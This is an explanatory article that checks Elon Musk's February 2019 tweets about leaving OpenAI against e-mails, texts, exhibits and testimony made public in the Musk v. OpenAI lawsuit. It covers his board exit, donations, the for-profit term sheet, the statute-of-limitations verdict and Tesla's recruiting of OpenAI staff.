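# Musk's February 2019 tweets about leaving OpenAI, compared with the evidence in Musk v. OpenAI

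## What Musk tweeted, and where the later evidence comes from

Elon Musk, chief executive of the car maker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, helped to found OpenAI in 2015. OpenAI was then a charity (the OpenAI Nonprofit) that did research on artificial intelligence, and Musk sat on its board until February 2018. In February 2019, he explained in a few tweets why he and OpenAI had parted. He sued OpenAI and its leaders in 2024. The lawsuit, Musk v. OpenAI, went to trial in 2026 under the caption Musk v. Altman and made public e-mails, text messages, parts of a private journal and sworn testimony. With that material, readers can compare the tweets with what the people involved were writing to each other at the time.

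### The occasion: GPT-2

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2. It was a language model, a program that learns to predict the next word of a text and can then continue any passage a user gives it. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the model had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and learned from 8 million web pages. OpenAI also reported that it could stay coherent for a page or more, and that about half of its attempts on familiar subjects were reasonable. In one sample that caught reporters' attention, the program continued two sentences about a stolen train carriage of nuclear material into a convincing news story several paragraphs long (Daily Caller News Foundation, 2019).

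OpenAI withheld the full model, the training data and the training code because it was concerned that people might use the model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, or automatically produce abuse, spam and phishing messages. It released a much smaller version, some code for generating text with it, and a technical paper. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure it was right. It also acknowledged that some researchers already had the means to reproduce the work.

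Selected journalists had received the news in advance under an embargo, so a batch of stories appeared on the same day. The Next Web later complained that a fair headline would have announced only an improved model for generating text. Many headlines emphasized the danger instead, and several featured Musk. The full headline of Gizmodo's *Elon Musk-backed AI Company Claims It Made a Text Generator* also called the generator too dangerous to release. The subheading of The Week's *What makes OpenAI's text robot 'malicious'?* attributed the warning to an "Elon Musk-backed firm". The finance blog MishTalk even credited Musk with the invention, in *Musk Claims to Have Invented a Story Generator*. Stories that left him out of the headline usually mentioned him soon after. *AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators* (Cockburn, 2019) named him as OpenAI's backer in its opening sentence.

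Gizmodo's report added that Musk had become less involved in OpenAI, but still listed him among its main funders. A reader who saw only the headlines would have thought GPT-2 was in some sense Musk's.

### The tweets

Musk's first post was a correction to another user's tweet about the text generator. He wrote, "I've not been involved closely with OpenAI for over a year", and added that he did not have "mgmt or board oversight". The Daily Caller News Foundation reproduced the post but described the other user only as a follower, so the tweet Musk was answering remains unidentified.

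Musk gave reasons for leaving in two more posts, which Business Insider later quoted together. He wrote that he had needed to solve "a painfully large number of engineering & manufacturing problems" at SpaceX and especially at Tesla. He added that Tesla was "competing for some of same people as OpenAI" and that he "didn't agree with some of what OpenAI team wanted to do". For all these reasons, he wrote, it was "just better to part ways on good terms".

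Musk had left OpenAI's board a year before the tweets, as Gismatullin (2019) pointed out for Bloomberg in *Elon Musk Left OpenAI to Focus on Tesla, SpaceX*. Some outlets nevertheless took the tweets for a resignation. The Daily Caller News Foundation reported that Musk was leaving OpenAI after it had built a program that could write fake news, and Christian's article had a similar headline, *Elon Musk Quits Research Group That Built "Fake News" Generator*. GPT-2 prompted the tweets, but it cannot have been the reason Musk left.

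Reporters also differed over which of Musk's reasons counted most. Gismatullin's story ran under a headline about Tesla and SpaceX but opened with Musk's disagreements with OpenAI. Christian guessed that the decision had more to do with managing time than with ideology. Musk didn't rank his reasons in the tweets, except to put Tesla's problems ahead of SpaceX's.

Musk's posts are stamped 17 February 2019, a Sunday, but Christian placed them on Saturday. Both can be right, because stamps on embedded tweets do not follow California time. Musk posted about Tesla's production at 4:15 p.m. Pacific time on 19 February, according to Fortune (2019). He corrected himself about four hours later, when it was still the 19th in California, but the correction as reproduced by the business site Verdict (2019) is dated 20 February. That fits Universal Time, which is eight hours ahead of California in winter.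 A tweet sent from California after 4 p.m. on Saturday the 16th would therefore carry Sunday's date. The hour of Musk's posts is unconfirmed, so he may have written them on the evening of the 16th.

### OpenAI's announcement of February 2018

OpenAI had given its own, much shorter explanation a year earlier, in a post welcoming new donors. After naming the donors and three new advisers, OpenAI (2018) wrote that Musk "will depart the OpenAI Board but will continue to donate and advise". The only reason it gave was that Tesla was becoming more focused on AI and his leaving would "eliminate a potential future conflict for Elon". The press repeated this largely unchanged. Huddleston (2018), in *Elon Musk Is Leaving the Board of an AI Safety Group*, connected the conflict with Tesla's work on self-driving cars and repeated that Musk would remain an adviser and donor.

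Musk's account breaks down into six claims, and very few of them have a counterpart in the older text.

| Claim | Musk, February 2019 | OpenAI, February 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| No close involvement | Not "involved closely" for over a year | He will go on donating and advising |
| No formal power | No "mgmt or board oversight" | He will leave the board |
| Workload | Engineering and manufacturing problems at Tesla and SpaceX | No mention |
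| Competition for staff | Tesla wanted some of the same people | A possible future conflict, with no mention of staff |
| Disagreement | He disagreed with some of the team's plans | No mention |
| Good terms | They parted "on good terms" | No direct statement, though the promise of money and advice suggests it |

The two public statements come closest to overlapping on Tesla, but OpenAI wrote of a conflict that might arise later, while Musk wrote of competition that was already going on when he left. These accounts need not contradict each other, since a company can compete for researchers now and for products later. Still, OpenAI's readers in 2018 would not have learned that OpenAI and Tesla were competing for the same people, or that there had been any disagreement. Musk was more open about the disagreement in his tweets.

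Musk's claim that he had not been closely involved with OpenAI for "over a year" can be literally true only if his close involvement ended before OpenAI announced his departure. OpenAI's post is dated 20 February 2018, though Motherboard reported that it went up late on Monday evening, the 19th. The tweets came a few days less than a year after either date. The claim also has to fit with OpenAI's promise, which was not in Musk's own words, that he would keep advising. How far he kept that promise depends on the updates he received and the payments he made after leaving, none of which the public could see in 2019.

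### How the private record became public

Musk first sued in a California state court, on 29 February 2024. In March, OpenAI responded by publishing a selection of emails on its website, along with its own account of the break. OpenAI wrote that Musk had wanted control of a planned for-profit company and then a merger with Tesla, and had left saying that he would build a competitor to Google's DeepMind himself. OpenAI's 2018 announcement had mentioned none of this, so anything missing from Musk's tweets was also missing from OpenAI's public account until after he sued.

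Musk filed a new case in federal court on 5 August 2024. The 83-page complaint, *Elon Musk v. Samuel Altman* (2024), named OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman, his co-founder Greg Brockman, and several OpenAI companies as defendants. Court filings in November 2024 added many more e-mails from OpenAI's early years. That month, Musk asked the judge to stop OpenAI from becoming a for-profit business.

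OpenAI replied in December 2024 with a second post, which used a timeline and further e-mails to argue that Musk himself had wanted a for-profit OpenAI. In an item from December 2018, two months before the tweets, Musk told OpenAI's leaders to raise "billions per year immediately or forget it". The next item is the March 2019 announcement of OpenAI LP, the company with capped returns for investors. The timeline has no entry for the tweets.

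Many readers know these messages from an online compilation, *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. It combines, in one sequence, documents from the lawsuit and e-mails that OpenAI picked for its own website.

The third body of evidence came with the trial. Law360 reported that in January 2026 the judge refused to rule for OpenAI before trial on Musk's claim that false promises about staying a nonprofit had duped him into donating. By early February, excerpts from Brockman's personal journal had become public through the case. Jury selection began on 27 April 2026, and Musk testified from 28 to 30 April. Later witnesses included Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI board member who has children with Musk, and Satya Nadella, chief executive of Microsoft, which had invested in OpenAI.

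Each side chose what to publish, and a genuine e-mail can mislead if the messages around it are missing. This limits all three bodies of evidence, though not equally. OpenAI's posts are the most selective. OpenAI wrote them as a defendant to win an argument, and it alone decided which e-mails to show and where to cut them. Musk was just as free to choose what to include in his court filings, which argued the opposite case.

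Trial exhibits, the documents entered as evidence, can reveal more because each party in an American civil case can force the other to hand over documents it would rather keep private. Lawyers still choose which of those documents to show the jury, and the judge decides which subjects are allowed. In this trial, she excluded testimony on whether AI might threaten human existence.

Testimony has the advantage of an oath and hostile questioning. But witnesses in 2026 were describing conversations from 2017 and 2018, after the two sides had become commercial rivals and with a great deal of money at stake. A message someone wrote in February 2018 is normally better evidence of what they thought then than their memory of it eight years later. The absence of a message is much weaker evidence, because the founders of a small laboratory would have settled many things by talking.

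### Verdict, appeal and the tweets in court

The trial ended on 18 May 2026 without resolving the merits of Musk's claims. *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026) reports that the nine jurors deliberated for less than two hours and found that he had sued after the statute of limitations expired. This legal deadline for bringing a claim can depend on when the claimant knew or should have known of the harm.

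The claims at trial were breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, according to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al*, and the jury was advisory, so its finding took effect only when the judge adopted it. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers did so and dismissed the claims against OpenAI, Altman, Brockman and Microsoft. She said substantial evidence supported the finding, The Decoder (2026) reported. The jurors answered only the verdict form's questions about the deadline and did not decide the allegations themselves. The verdict therefore doesn't settle whether OpenAI's leaders broke a promise or which side's account of Musk's departure is right.

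Musk said the remaining question was "WHEN they did it" and announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. In a statement carried by the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*, he argued that the result would set a precedent for looting charities. It is unconfirmed whether the appeals court has acted since then.

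The February 2019 tweets would seem to have some value as evidence in a dispute over what Musk knew and when. In them he said publicly, five years before he sued, that he had disagreed with OpenAI's plans. But he didn't specify which plans, and he was writing a month before OpenAI LP was announced, so the tweets could have been of only limited use to a lawyer.

No evidence has turned up that either side entered the tweets as an exhibit or questioned Musk about them in deposition or on the stand, but that doesn't prove neither side did. *A Musk-Altman spat about Microsoft* (techyes, 2026), a copy of live coverage from the courtroom, reports Musk's testimony about a later occasion, when he objected on Twitter to Microsoft's exclusive licence for GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2. Musk testified that Altman got in touch at once to reassure him that OpenAI was keeping to its mission as a nonprofit.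 He also said his relationship with OpenAI had gone through phases, from enthusiastic support to uncertainty and then to the conviction that its leaders were "looting the nonprofit".

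## How closely Musk was still involved with OpenAI

A year before the tweets, Musk had warned OpenAI's leaders that he might distance himself from them in public. On 31 January 2018 he wrote to Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, that he respected their abilities but was unhappy with how OpenAI was run, which was why he had had "trouble engaging with OpenAI in recent months". He would engage a lot more if they fixed the problems, but otherwise he would "drop to near zero and publicly reduce" his association. He did not want people to think he had more influence over OpenAI, or spent more time on it, than he really did. Field's *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman* lists this e-mail as Exhibit 749.

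OpenAI's announcement three weeks later carried out only part of Musk's threat, because it promised that he would continue donating and advising. Reporters kept describing him as OpenAI's backer, and coverage of GPT-2 put that description in headlines. Musk's tweets corrected the mismatch he had complained about in January 2018, so he had a motive for writing them that did not depend on what he thought of GPT-2. That motive could also have led him to exaggerate his distance from OpenAI.

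### Counting the year

Musk's phrase "over a year" referred to his close involvement with OpenAI, not his board seat. In his January 2018 e-mail, written 382 days before the tweets, he already described months of weak engagement. By his own account at the time, his close involvement had ended around late 2017, so "over a year" is accurate.

Musk was giving OpenAI little time that winter, but his opinion still mattered. In the same e-mail he refused to support an initial coin offering (ICO), a sale of digital tokens that OpenAI's leaders were considering to raise money. Brockman replied that evening that he respected the decision and that it matched their own thinking. By late March, OpenAI had dropped the idea. Musk's refusal may not have been the only reason, but his co-founders had clearly wanted his answer. But this exchange took place more than a year before the tweets.

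Musk formally left OpenAI's board less than a year before the tweets. On 25 March 2018, more than a month after OpenAI had announced his departure, Shivon Zilis told him that he was "still technically on the board". According to *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, she suggested that he send Altman a one-line resignation effective 20 February, 362 days before the tweets. OpenAI (2025), in a motion asking the judge to decide the case without a trial, put the effective date at 21 February, 361 days before the tweets. The day Musk actually sent his resignation is unconfirmed. If he sent it only after Zilis's reminder, he was formally a director until less than eleven months before he tweeted.

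The tweet is consistent with this evidence. Musk wrote that he did not have management or board oversight, which was true in February 2019, and he didn't say when he had lost it. The late paperwork slightly supports him, because if he needed reminding that he was still a director, he was probably not overseeing much.

### What OpenAI kept telling him

Musk gave up his authority over OpenAI in early 2018 but kept his access to information, mainly through Zilis. Local News Matters (2026) reported her testimony that she had turned down Brockman's offer to become OpenAI's chief operating officer and instead advised the laboratory, unpaid, for ten hours a week. She later worked for Musk at Tesla, SpaceX and his brain-implant company Neuralink. OpenAI described her as its liaison with Musk during the 2017 negotiations.

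In February 2018, around the time Musk told the others that he was leaving the board, Zilis texted him to ask whether she should stay close to OpenAI "to keep info flowing" or begin to pull away. He answered "Close and friendly", and in the same message told her about a plan to hire some of OpenAI's staff for Tesla.

On the stand, Zilis gave the exchange a gentler meaning, saying she had been asking whether Musk wanted, "in his heart of hearts", to continue with OpenAI. California Insider quoted her as saying that he and the other founders were going through a "weird half breakup" but were still meeting, and that he was still donating. Hinchliffe (2026), in *Shivon Zilis was caught between Elon Musk, OpenAI, and motherhood*, reported her explanation for why they needed a go-between: "Candidly they were kind of bad at speaking together sometimes". She could have had both motives, but her question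 in 2018 was explicitly about information, and that is stronger evidence than an interpretation she offered eight years later.

Her reports to Musk were detailed. In the March e-mail she said Altman was considering a new kind of investment that would let companies earn up to 50 times their money. She also named Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora, as Musk's likely replacement on the board. On 23 April she wrote that OpenAI would raise money through an unusual subsidiary by selling equity with a fixed maximum return, and that Altman wanted to close a first round within four to six weeks. She included technical news too, including that OpenAI's rapid progress at the video game Dota had led some staff to expect AGI sooner. She sent another fundraising update in July.

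The April report also contains some of the best evidence for Musk's side. Zilis told him that she had moved most of her OpenAI hours to Neuralink and Tesla, which had "naturally happened with you stepping off the board". She offered to put more time back into "OpenAI oversight" if he preferred. Her offer suggests that she had been watching OpenAI for him and was now doing less of it.

Altman also wrote to Musk directly. On 2 April 2018 he sent Musk a draft of OpenAI's charter, a statement of principles it planned to publish the following week, and asked for his thoughts. Musk replied "Sounds fine" 51 minutes later. The draft said that OpenAI expected safety and security concerns to reduce how much of its research it published. Ten months later, OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 for this kind of reason. Musk had therefore seen and approved the general policy behind the GPT-2 decision, which put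 his name in the headlines.

On 31 August 2018 Altman sent Musk the term sheet for the company that became OpenAI LP (Exhibit 236). A term sheet sets out the main conditions of an investment before lawyers write the full contracts. In a large purple box in this one, OpenAI warned possible investors that they could lose everything and that it would be wise to treat any investment "in the spirit of a donation". The company's mission would take precedence over profit, and the directors of the OpenAI Nonprofit would owe their duties to the nonprofit alone. Altman told Musk that he did not expect to take any shares, because he liked the idea of having no conflict of interest.

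The message closest to GPT-2 is one Altman sent Musk on 17 December 2018. He reported plans for a last Dota tournament, robot hands that could handle a Rubik's cube, and moving OpenAI's computing from Google to Microsoft. He also wrote, "We are also making fast progress on language", and hoped that within a year OpenAI could generate short stories and build a good dialogue program. Musk replied "Sounds good" within five minutes and suggested meeting in San Francisco that Wednesday evening.

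OpenAI announced GPT-2 fifty-nine days later. Musk had therefore already been told that its language research was going well, and GPT-2's ability to continue a story can't have been a complete surprise to him. But in the public part of the e-mail, Altman did not name the model or mention any plan to withhold it. OpenAI blacked out the passage that follows the sentences on language, and the two men may have said more in person. It is unconfirmed whether Musk knew of GPT-2 itself before the announcement.

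Altman kept asking Musk for advice. Musk's replies about the charter and the December update were only a few words each, and he gave no opinion beyond approval. He wrote at greater length in late December 2018, when he told OpenAI's leaders that they had no chance against Google without far more money. In the written record, people often consulted Musk and he sometimes gave strong opinions, but he did little regular work. The record probably understates his role somewhat, since Altman and Zilis both arranged for him to hear news by phone or in person.

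### Donations and rent

Musk had cut his funding before he left the board. In August 2017, while the founders were arguing over a new structure for OpenAI, his money manager Jared Birchall withheld the usual $5 million quarterly donation and asked whether to keep withholding it. Musk said yes (Exhibit 662). He did not resume the quarterly payments, but he kept paying the rent for OpenAI's offices until 2020. He testified that he gave $38 million in total "in strict monetary terms", according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*.

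Most of Musk's roughly $38 million in support came in 2016 and 2017. Birchall's August 2017 tally (Exhibit 646) gives $15.4 million for 2016 and $16 million for 2017, which leaves about $6.6 million for the following three years. The monthly lease payment in 2017 was $175,000 (Exhibit 60), and three years at that rate would come to $6.3 million. These rough figures fit the description of Musk's later support as largely rent.

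Musk was also still connected to OpenAI through the Pioneer Building in San Francisco, which OpenAI shared with his company Neuralink. In 2016 he had told Birchall to think of it as a Musk Foundation building because he was "personally on the hook" for the lease (Exhibit 539). The rent he paid therefore helped house his own company as well as a charity. In January 2019, a month before the tweets, he and Birchall discussed OpenAI's request that Neuralink pay its share of the building's costs. Musk offered $250,000 for 2017 and $1 million for 2018 (Exhibit 857).

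Musk did not gain power over OpenAI by funding it. Much of the money passed through donor-advised funds, which are accounts held at a charity. The donor gets an immediate tax deduction but can then only recommend where the money goes. In their 2025 motion, OpenAI's lawyers argued that Musk had given his cash to such funds and to another intermediary, and so had never legally donated it to OpenAI. OpenAI received about $133.2 million in contributions between 2016 and 2020, and the $38 million linked to Musk was about 29% of that.

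In February 2019, Musk was still paying the rent on OpenAI's office. This doesn't contradict his tweets, which didn't mention money. But someone who read in them that he had not been closely involved for over a year would probably not have guessed it.

### What Musk told Gabe Newell in private

In November 2018, three months before the tweets, Musk wrote to Gabe Newell, a co-founder of the video game company Valve, that his involvement in OpenAI was "very limited at this point" (Exhibit 844). He still gave some financial support and received "verbal and email updates every few weeks from Sam Altman", but he did not spend time there. He said he had lost confidence that OpenAI could find the resources to be an effective counterweight to Google and its laboratory DeepMind, and had decided to attempt that through Tesla instead. He explained that Tesla had billions of dollars a year in cash flow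 to build hardware, and so had "at least a dark horse chance to keep Google honest".

This e-mail to Newell is the closest private equivalent of the tweets. Musk was not writing for the public, and there was no sign yet of a lawsuit. Newell could also have noticed an obvious falsehood, because Zilis had named him that April as the only member so far of OpenAI's informal advisory board. Musk had some reason to play OpenAI down, since he was trying to interest Newell in Tesla's AI work. But the e-mail agrees with the other evidence on the payments, the updates and how little time Musk spent on OpenAI.

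Musk told Newell much the same thing about his involvement as he later told the public, though the "very limited" he used with Newell is if anything stronger than the public "not involved closely". He also told Newell that he was still paying and still hearing from Altman every few weeks. He said to Newell that he had lost faith in OpenAI and was building an alternative at Tesla, whereas his public account mentioned only competition for staff and an unspecified disagreement.

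### The announcement of OpenAI LP

Musk continued to receive updates after the tweets. On 6 March 2019, seventeen days later, Altman sent him a draft of the post announcing OpenAI LP and asked whether he had "anything to add/edit". Altman also wanted his advice on a possible investment of several billion dollars. The draft already contained a sentence saying that Musk had left the nonprofit's board in February 2018 and was not involved with OpenAI LP. Zilis pointed this sentence out to Musk (Exhibit 862), and the day before the announcement Altman texted him to check the wording about his past role (Exhibit 863).

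OpenAI published the post on 11 March. That afternoon Musk forwarded Altman a Bloomberg story whose headline called OpenAI a research group "Co-Founded by Elon Musk" and reported its new for-profit arm. He asked Altman to "be explicit that I have no financial interest" in that arm. Altman replied seven minutes later that he was on it. In its 2025 motion, OpenAI presented the request as Musk's response to the draft of the post, but in the compiled e-mails he made it when he forwarded the Bloomberg story, five days after receiving the draft.

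As with GPT-2, Musk acted when a headline tied his name to something OpenAI had done. He was correct that he had no stake in the new company. He had considered investing and declined, but had said he was "supportive in spirit", according to documents that OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy put to Zilis at the trial. In the same month, Musk told OpenAI to state his distance more clearly and received its announcement before the public did. In April Altman contacted him again, this time about Microsoft's investment (Exhibit 869).

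### Why his knowledge mattered in court

Five years later, what Musk had known in 2018 and 2019 became a central question in his lawsuit. The jurors first had to decide whether he had waited too long to sue (Swift, 2026, *Jurors in Musk-OpenAI trial in US face tough call*), and they found that he had.

*How Musk Might Defeat the Statute of Limitations Defense* uses a cut-off date of 5 August 2021, three years before Musk's federal suit of August 2024. If the harm had happened by then and Musk knew or should have known of it, he sued too late, unless he had a legal ground for delaying the start of the limitation period. In its motion, OpenAI also argued for a two-year limit on part of the unjust enrichment claim. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that Microsoft, which Musk did not sue until November 2024, argued for a cut-off in November 2021. The 2018 term sheet and the 2019 announcement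 came well before all of these cut-offs.

According to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026), OpenAI's lawyers argued that Musk had known about and supported the for-profit subsidiary, and that he sued only once OpenAI had become a formidable rival to his own AI company, xAI. Zilis's reports, the term sheet and the draft post all helped their case, because each had reached Musk before or soon after OpenAI LP was created.

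Musk accepted that he had known of some for-profit plans. He testified that he did not object to investors in a nonprofit's subsidiary earning capped returns, unless the caps were so high that profits were effectively unlimited. He said the harm came later, when the for-profit side overwhelmed the charity, and that Altman had reassured him until then. His lawyer, Steven Molo, pointed to the message Altman had sent with the draft announcement, in which Altman wrote that investors understood they "should never expect a profit".

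One difficulty with this answer is that if a high cap was the danger sign, Musk knew about it. Zilis had told him in March 2018 of a cap at 50 times the investment, and the draft he received a year later set the first investors' cap at 100 times. But a cap of 100 times on a risky first round does not prove that the nonprofit would lose control, and OpenAI was still promising that it wouldn't.

The sharpest questioning concerned the term sheet. "My testimony is I didn't read the fine print, just the headline", Musk said, as the Miami Herald quoted him. He also admitted that he had not read the whole document, which was apparently four pages long, according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*. OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt confronted him with his deposition, in which he had said several times that he did not think he had read it or looked at it closely. Savitt then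 asked him to identify any message from 2018 or 2019 in which he objected to the changes. Musk repeated that he was fine with a capped for-profit arm, which Savitt said was not his question. (Reuters' *Musk testifies he did not read 'fine print'* (2026) dates the term sheet to August 2017, a year too early.)

Birchall read the term sheet the day it arrived. In an e-mail to Zilis that day, he called it a "pretty plain vanilla for-profit structure" and doubted that it could be squared with talk of a noble cause (Exhibit 828). But he testified that he had never discussed the term sheet with Musk, Courthouse News reported. His evidence helps Musk on the question of what he actually knew, because it gives no sign that anyone explained the document to him. It also suggests that Musk could have understood the plan by reading a few pages or by asking Birchall, who managed his money.

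The judge sent the case to trial partly because the two sides disagreed about what Musk knew and when, a Washington Post reporter said on PBS. Musk's distance from OpenAI makes his claim that he skimmed the term sheet more believable, since a busy man who has given up on a project may well not study its paperwork. His distance is a weaker defence against the charge that he should have known about the plan, because Altman had emailed it to him nearly six months before the tweets.

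## Tesla's workload and its competition with OpenAI for staff

Two of the reasons Musk gave for leaving OpenAI were that he had been busy with problems at Tesla and SpaceX, and that Tesla was competing with OpenAI for staff. Both statements were true, but his messages from the time give little sign that his workload was why he left, and he had started much of the competition himself.

### Workload

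Tesla did have the manufacturing problems Musk described. It had planned to be making 5,000 of its first mass-market car, the Model 3, each week by the end of 2017. It reported building only 2,425 in the last three months of that year, and did not reach 5,000 in a week until the end of June 2018. Musk left OpenAI's board during this delay.

Some of the best support for Musk's explanation comes from his opponents. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), a blog post from three months before the trial, describes a conversation in October 2017, after the founders had failed to agree on a for-profit company. Zilis told Brockman and Sutskever that Musk might still be willing to form one with them, but not for another six to nine months. According to OpenAI, the delay would give everyone some distance from the negotiations and let Musk focus on increasing Model 3 production. OpenAI had no obvious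 reason to invent that detail, though it concerns Musk's reason for postponing a new company rather than for leaving the board.

Musk had been short of time before without leaving. In July 2016 he told Birchall he had had "very little bandwidth to think about the company" (Exhibit 80), but he stayed on the board for another year and a half. He could also make time when he wanted to. In September 2017, when the Model 3 was already behind schedule, Brockman asked how much of Musk's time to plan for over the coming weeks. Musk answered "top priority", according to call notes that OpenAI published.

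Musk and his co-founders were then planning a company that he expected to control, at least at first. In August 2017 Zilis told Musk that Brockman and Sutskever would accept him spending little time on the company if he had less control, but would accept him having more control only if he spent more time on it (Exhibit 152).

In the weeks before he left, Musk gave other explanations. His e-mail of 31 January 2018 blamed his poor engagement on how OpenAI was managed. When he discussed Tesla with Zilis in February, he talked about its AI work, saying he saw "little chance of OpenAI being a serious force if I focus on Tesla AI". That focus would have added to the workload he later gave as a reason for leaving. He gave Gabe Newell a similar reason that November, and testified in 2026 that he had stopped his donations because he was losing faith in OpenAI.

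Musk may not have needed to tell his co-founders that he was busy, since Tesla's troubles were in the news. His workload probably made him less attentive to OpenAI, but it looks like a secondary reason for leaving, even though he put it first in public.

### How Tesla hired Andrej Karpathy

Tesla borrowed researchers from OpenAI before it hired any. In early 2017 Musk asked OpenAI to send a team to help with Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. OpenAI says that Brockman, Sutskever, Scott Gray and Andrej Karpathy spent significant time on it. Karpathy was a computer vision specialist and a member of OpenAI's founding team. Brockman testified that the work lasted several months and that it was "pretty clear this was not something we could say no to", according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*.

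In June 2017 Karpathy agreed to become director of Tesla Vision. Musk, who was then a director of OpenAI, announced the hire in an e-mail, calling Karpathy "arguably the #2 guy in the world in computer vision", behind only Sutskever. "The OpenAI guys are gonna want to kill me", he wrote, but "it had to be done" (Exhibit 773).

Musk testified that he had not asked Karpathy to leave, and had hired him only after Karpathy said he was leaving OpenAI anyway. Brockman remembered Musk coming to him with "an apology and a confession" and saying that Karpathy had accepted his offer of a job running Autopilot. Both accounts could be true if Karpathy had told Musk, but not Brockman, that he planned to leave. But Musk clearly expected OpenAI to be angry, which is odd if he thought he was only hiring someone who was already leaving. His 2017 e-mail is better evidence of his attitude at the time than testimony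 he gave nine years later, though it doesn't show what Karpathy had told him.

After he hired Karpathy, Musk also asked for a list of OpenAI's top people to poach, according to *Musk's biggest loyalist became his biggest liability* (Lopatto, 2026). The article reports on Zilis's testimony and the documents OpenAI's lawyers showed her, but it doesn't give the date or wording of the request, so it is weaker evidence than the e-mail about Karpathy.

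Musk also demanded another list, showing what each employee had contributed. Lopatto (2026) reported in a live post from the trial that OpenAI then laid off five to ten people. The court heard that this damaged morale and made recruiting harder.

Musk had done a lot to build the OpenAI team that he later recruited from, and he knew how hard its best members would be to replace. In December 2015, when OpenAI's founders feared that DeepMind would try to lure away their new staff, he offered to call anyone who seemed uncertain. Two months later he told Brockman to raise salaries: "Whatever it takes to bring on ace talent is fine by me." Both messages are in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. Brockman told the court that Musk's involvement attracted some candidates and put off others, as reported in Slashdot's *Brockman Rebuts Musk's Take On Startup's History, Recounts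 Secret Work For Tesla*.

### Permission for Neuralink to recruit

In October 2017 Musk also gave Neuralink permission to recruit from OpenAI. He told Ben Rapoport, a Neuralink co-founder, to "Hire independently or directly from OpenAI" and said he had "no problem if you pitch people" there (Exhibit 719).

When Savitt, OpenAI's lawyer, showed the jury this e-mail, Musk objected that Savitt was misstating it. He said he had meant only that Neuralink could try to recruit from OpenAI or any other company, including Tesla and SpaceX. He may well have meant that, but OpenAI is the only employer he named in the part of the e-mail that was made public.

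That same month, according to OpenAI, Musk was trying to stop his co-founders from doing something similar. Zilis told Brockman and Sutskever that Musk wanted them to commit to the nonprofit by giving him two more board seats, promising not to quit for a period, and signing a non-solicit, an agreement not to recruit an organization's staff. They never agreed. They worried, among other things, that Musk could still start a competitor without consequence.

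This is OpenAI's version, written for a lawsuit, but an e-mail Musk sent in September supports part of it. He refused to keep funding OpenAI until Brockman and Sutskever had made "a firm commitment to stay", because otherwise he would be paying for them to create a startup (Exhibit 157). He reasonably feared that his donations would train a team that then left, and OpenAI had the same reason to fear losing staff to Tesla and Neuralink.

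### The offer to Altman

Lopatto reported that by November 2017 Musk was considering a "world-class AI lab" inside Tesla, and that he offered Altman a seat on Tesla's board as part of that effort. The Financial Times' *Elon Musk tried to recruit Sam Altman for role at Tesla* describes a broader attempt to hire OpenAI's founding team, including Brockman and Sutskever, to lead the lab. It dates the attempt to 2018, so the discussions may have continued through the winter.

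In late 2017 Zilis drafted ideas for an event to announce that Tesla was building a lab to rival DeepMind and Facebook's AI researchers. By early 2018 she had written out nine possible routes to AGI, most of them centred on Tesla. In one, Altman would run Tesla's AI work, and in another, Tesla would hire Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. These were suggestions to Musk that he didn't necessarily adopt, but the approach to Altman went beyond a suggestion.

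Altman's reaction was fairly relaxed, at least in private. In Brockman's notes of 6 November 2017, Altman suggested telling Musk that they wanted to continue with OpenAI and that it was fine for him to do something inside Tesla. Altman thought they should reconsider if it became "weirdly competitive". He also wanted Musk to stay on the board. Sutskever was more worried about depending on Tesla. So three months before Musk left, OpenAI's leaders already expected that he might set up a rival at Tesla.

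Tesla's offer to Altman went well beyond ordinary competition for researchers. If Musk had persuaded all three men to join Tesla, OpenAI would have lost the people who ran it, but none of them accepted.

### The recruiting plan of February 2018

Musk was more explicit about recruiting in his texts with Zilis on 16 February 2018, four days before OpenAI announced his departure. He told her to stay "close and friendly" with OpenAI, then wrote that "we are going to actively try to move three or four people" from OpenAI to Tesla. He expected others to follow over time without active recruiting (Exhibit 761).

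Zilis and Musk also discussed whom to approach. Zilis told Musk that Sutskever had been "visibly devastated" after the video meeting where Musk said he was leaving. She thought there was "some probability you could get Ilya if you wanted him", but did not know whether Musk wanted him. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) summarizes the exchange and contains no sign that Musk took up the suggestion.

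Musk wrote this at least four days before he left the board. When Zilis reminded him in March to resign formally, she also told him that Karpathy had candidates in the pipeline for Tesla's AI team. It is unconfirmed whether any of them worked at OpenAI.

### Who actually moved

Karpathy is the only OpenAI researcher whose move to Tesla in this period is well documented. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever stayed. Zilis shifted most of her hours away from OpenAI, but she already worked for Musk.

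Musk's lawyer, Molo, asked him whether he had seriously recruited anyone else from OpenAI for Tesla. "I don't think so", Musk said, according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*. He added that, as far as he knew, Neuralink had not poached anyone either. This is only his word, and it is hard to reconcile with his February 2018 announcement that he would actively try to move several people. Perhaps he dropped the plan, or made approaches that failed and no longer counts them as serious.

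TechCrunch's *On the stand, Elon Musk can't escape his own tweets* includes Karpathy among the OpenAI leaders Musk tried to hire when he left the board in 2018, but Karpathy had gone to Tesla eight months earlier. Without him, the 2018 hiring plan has no confirmed recruits.

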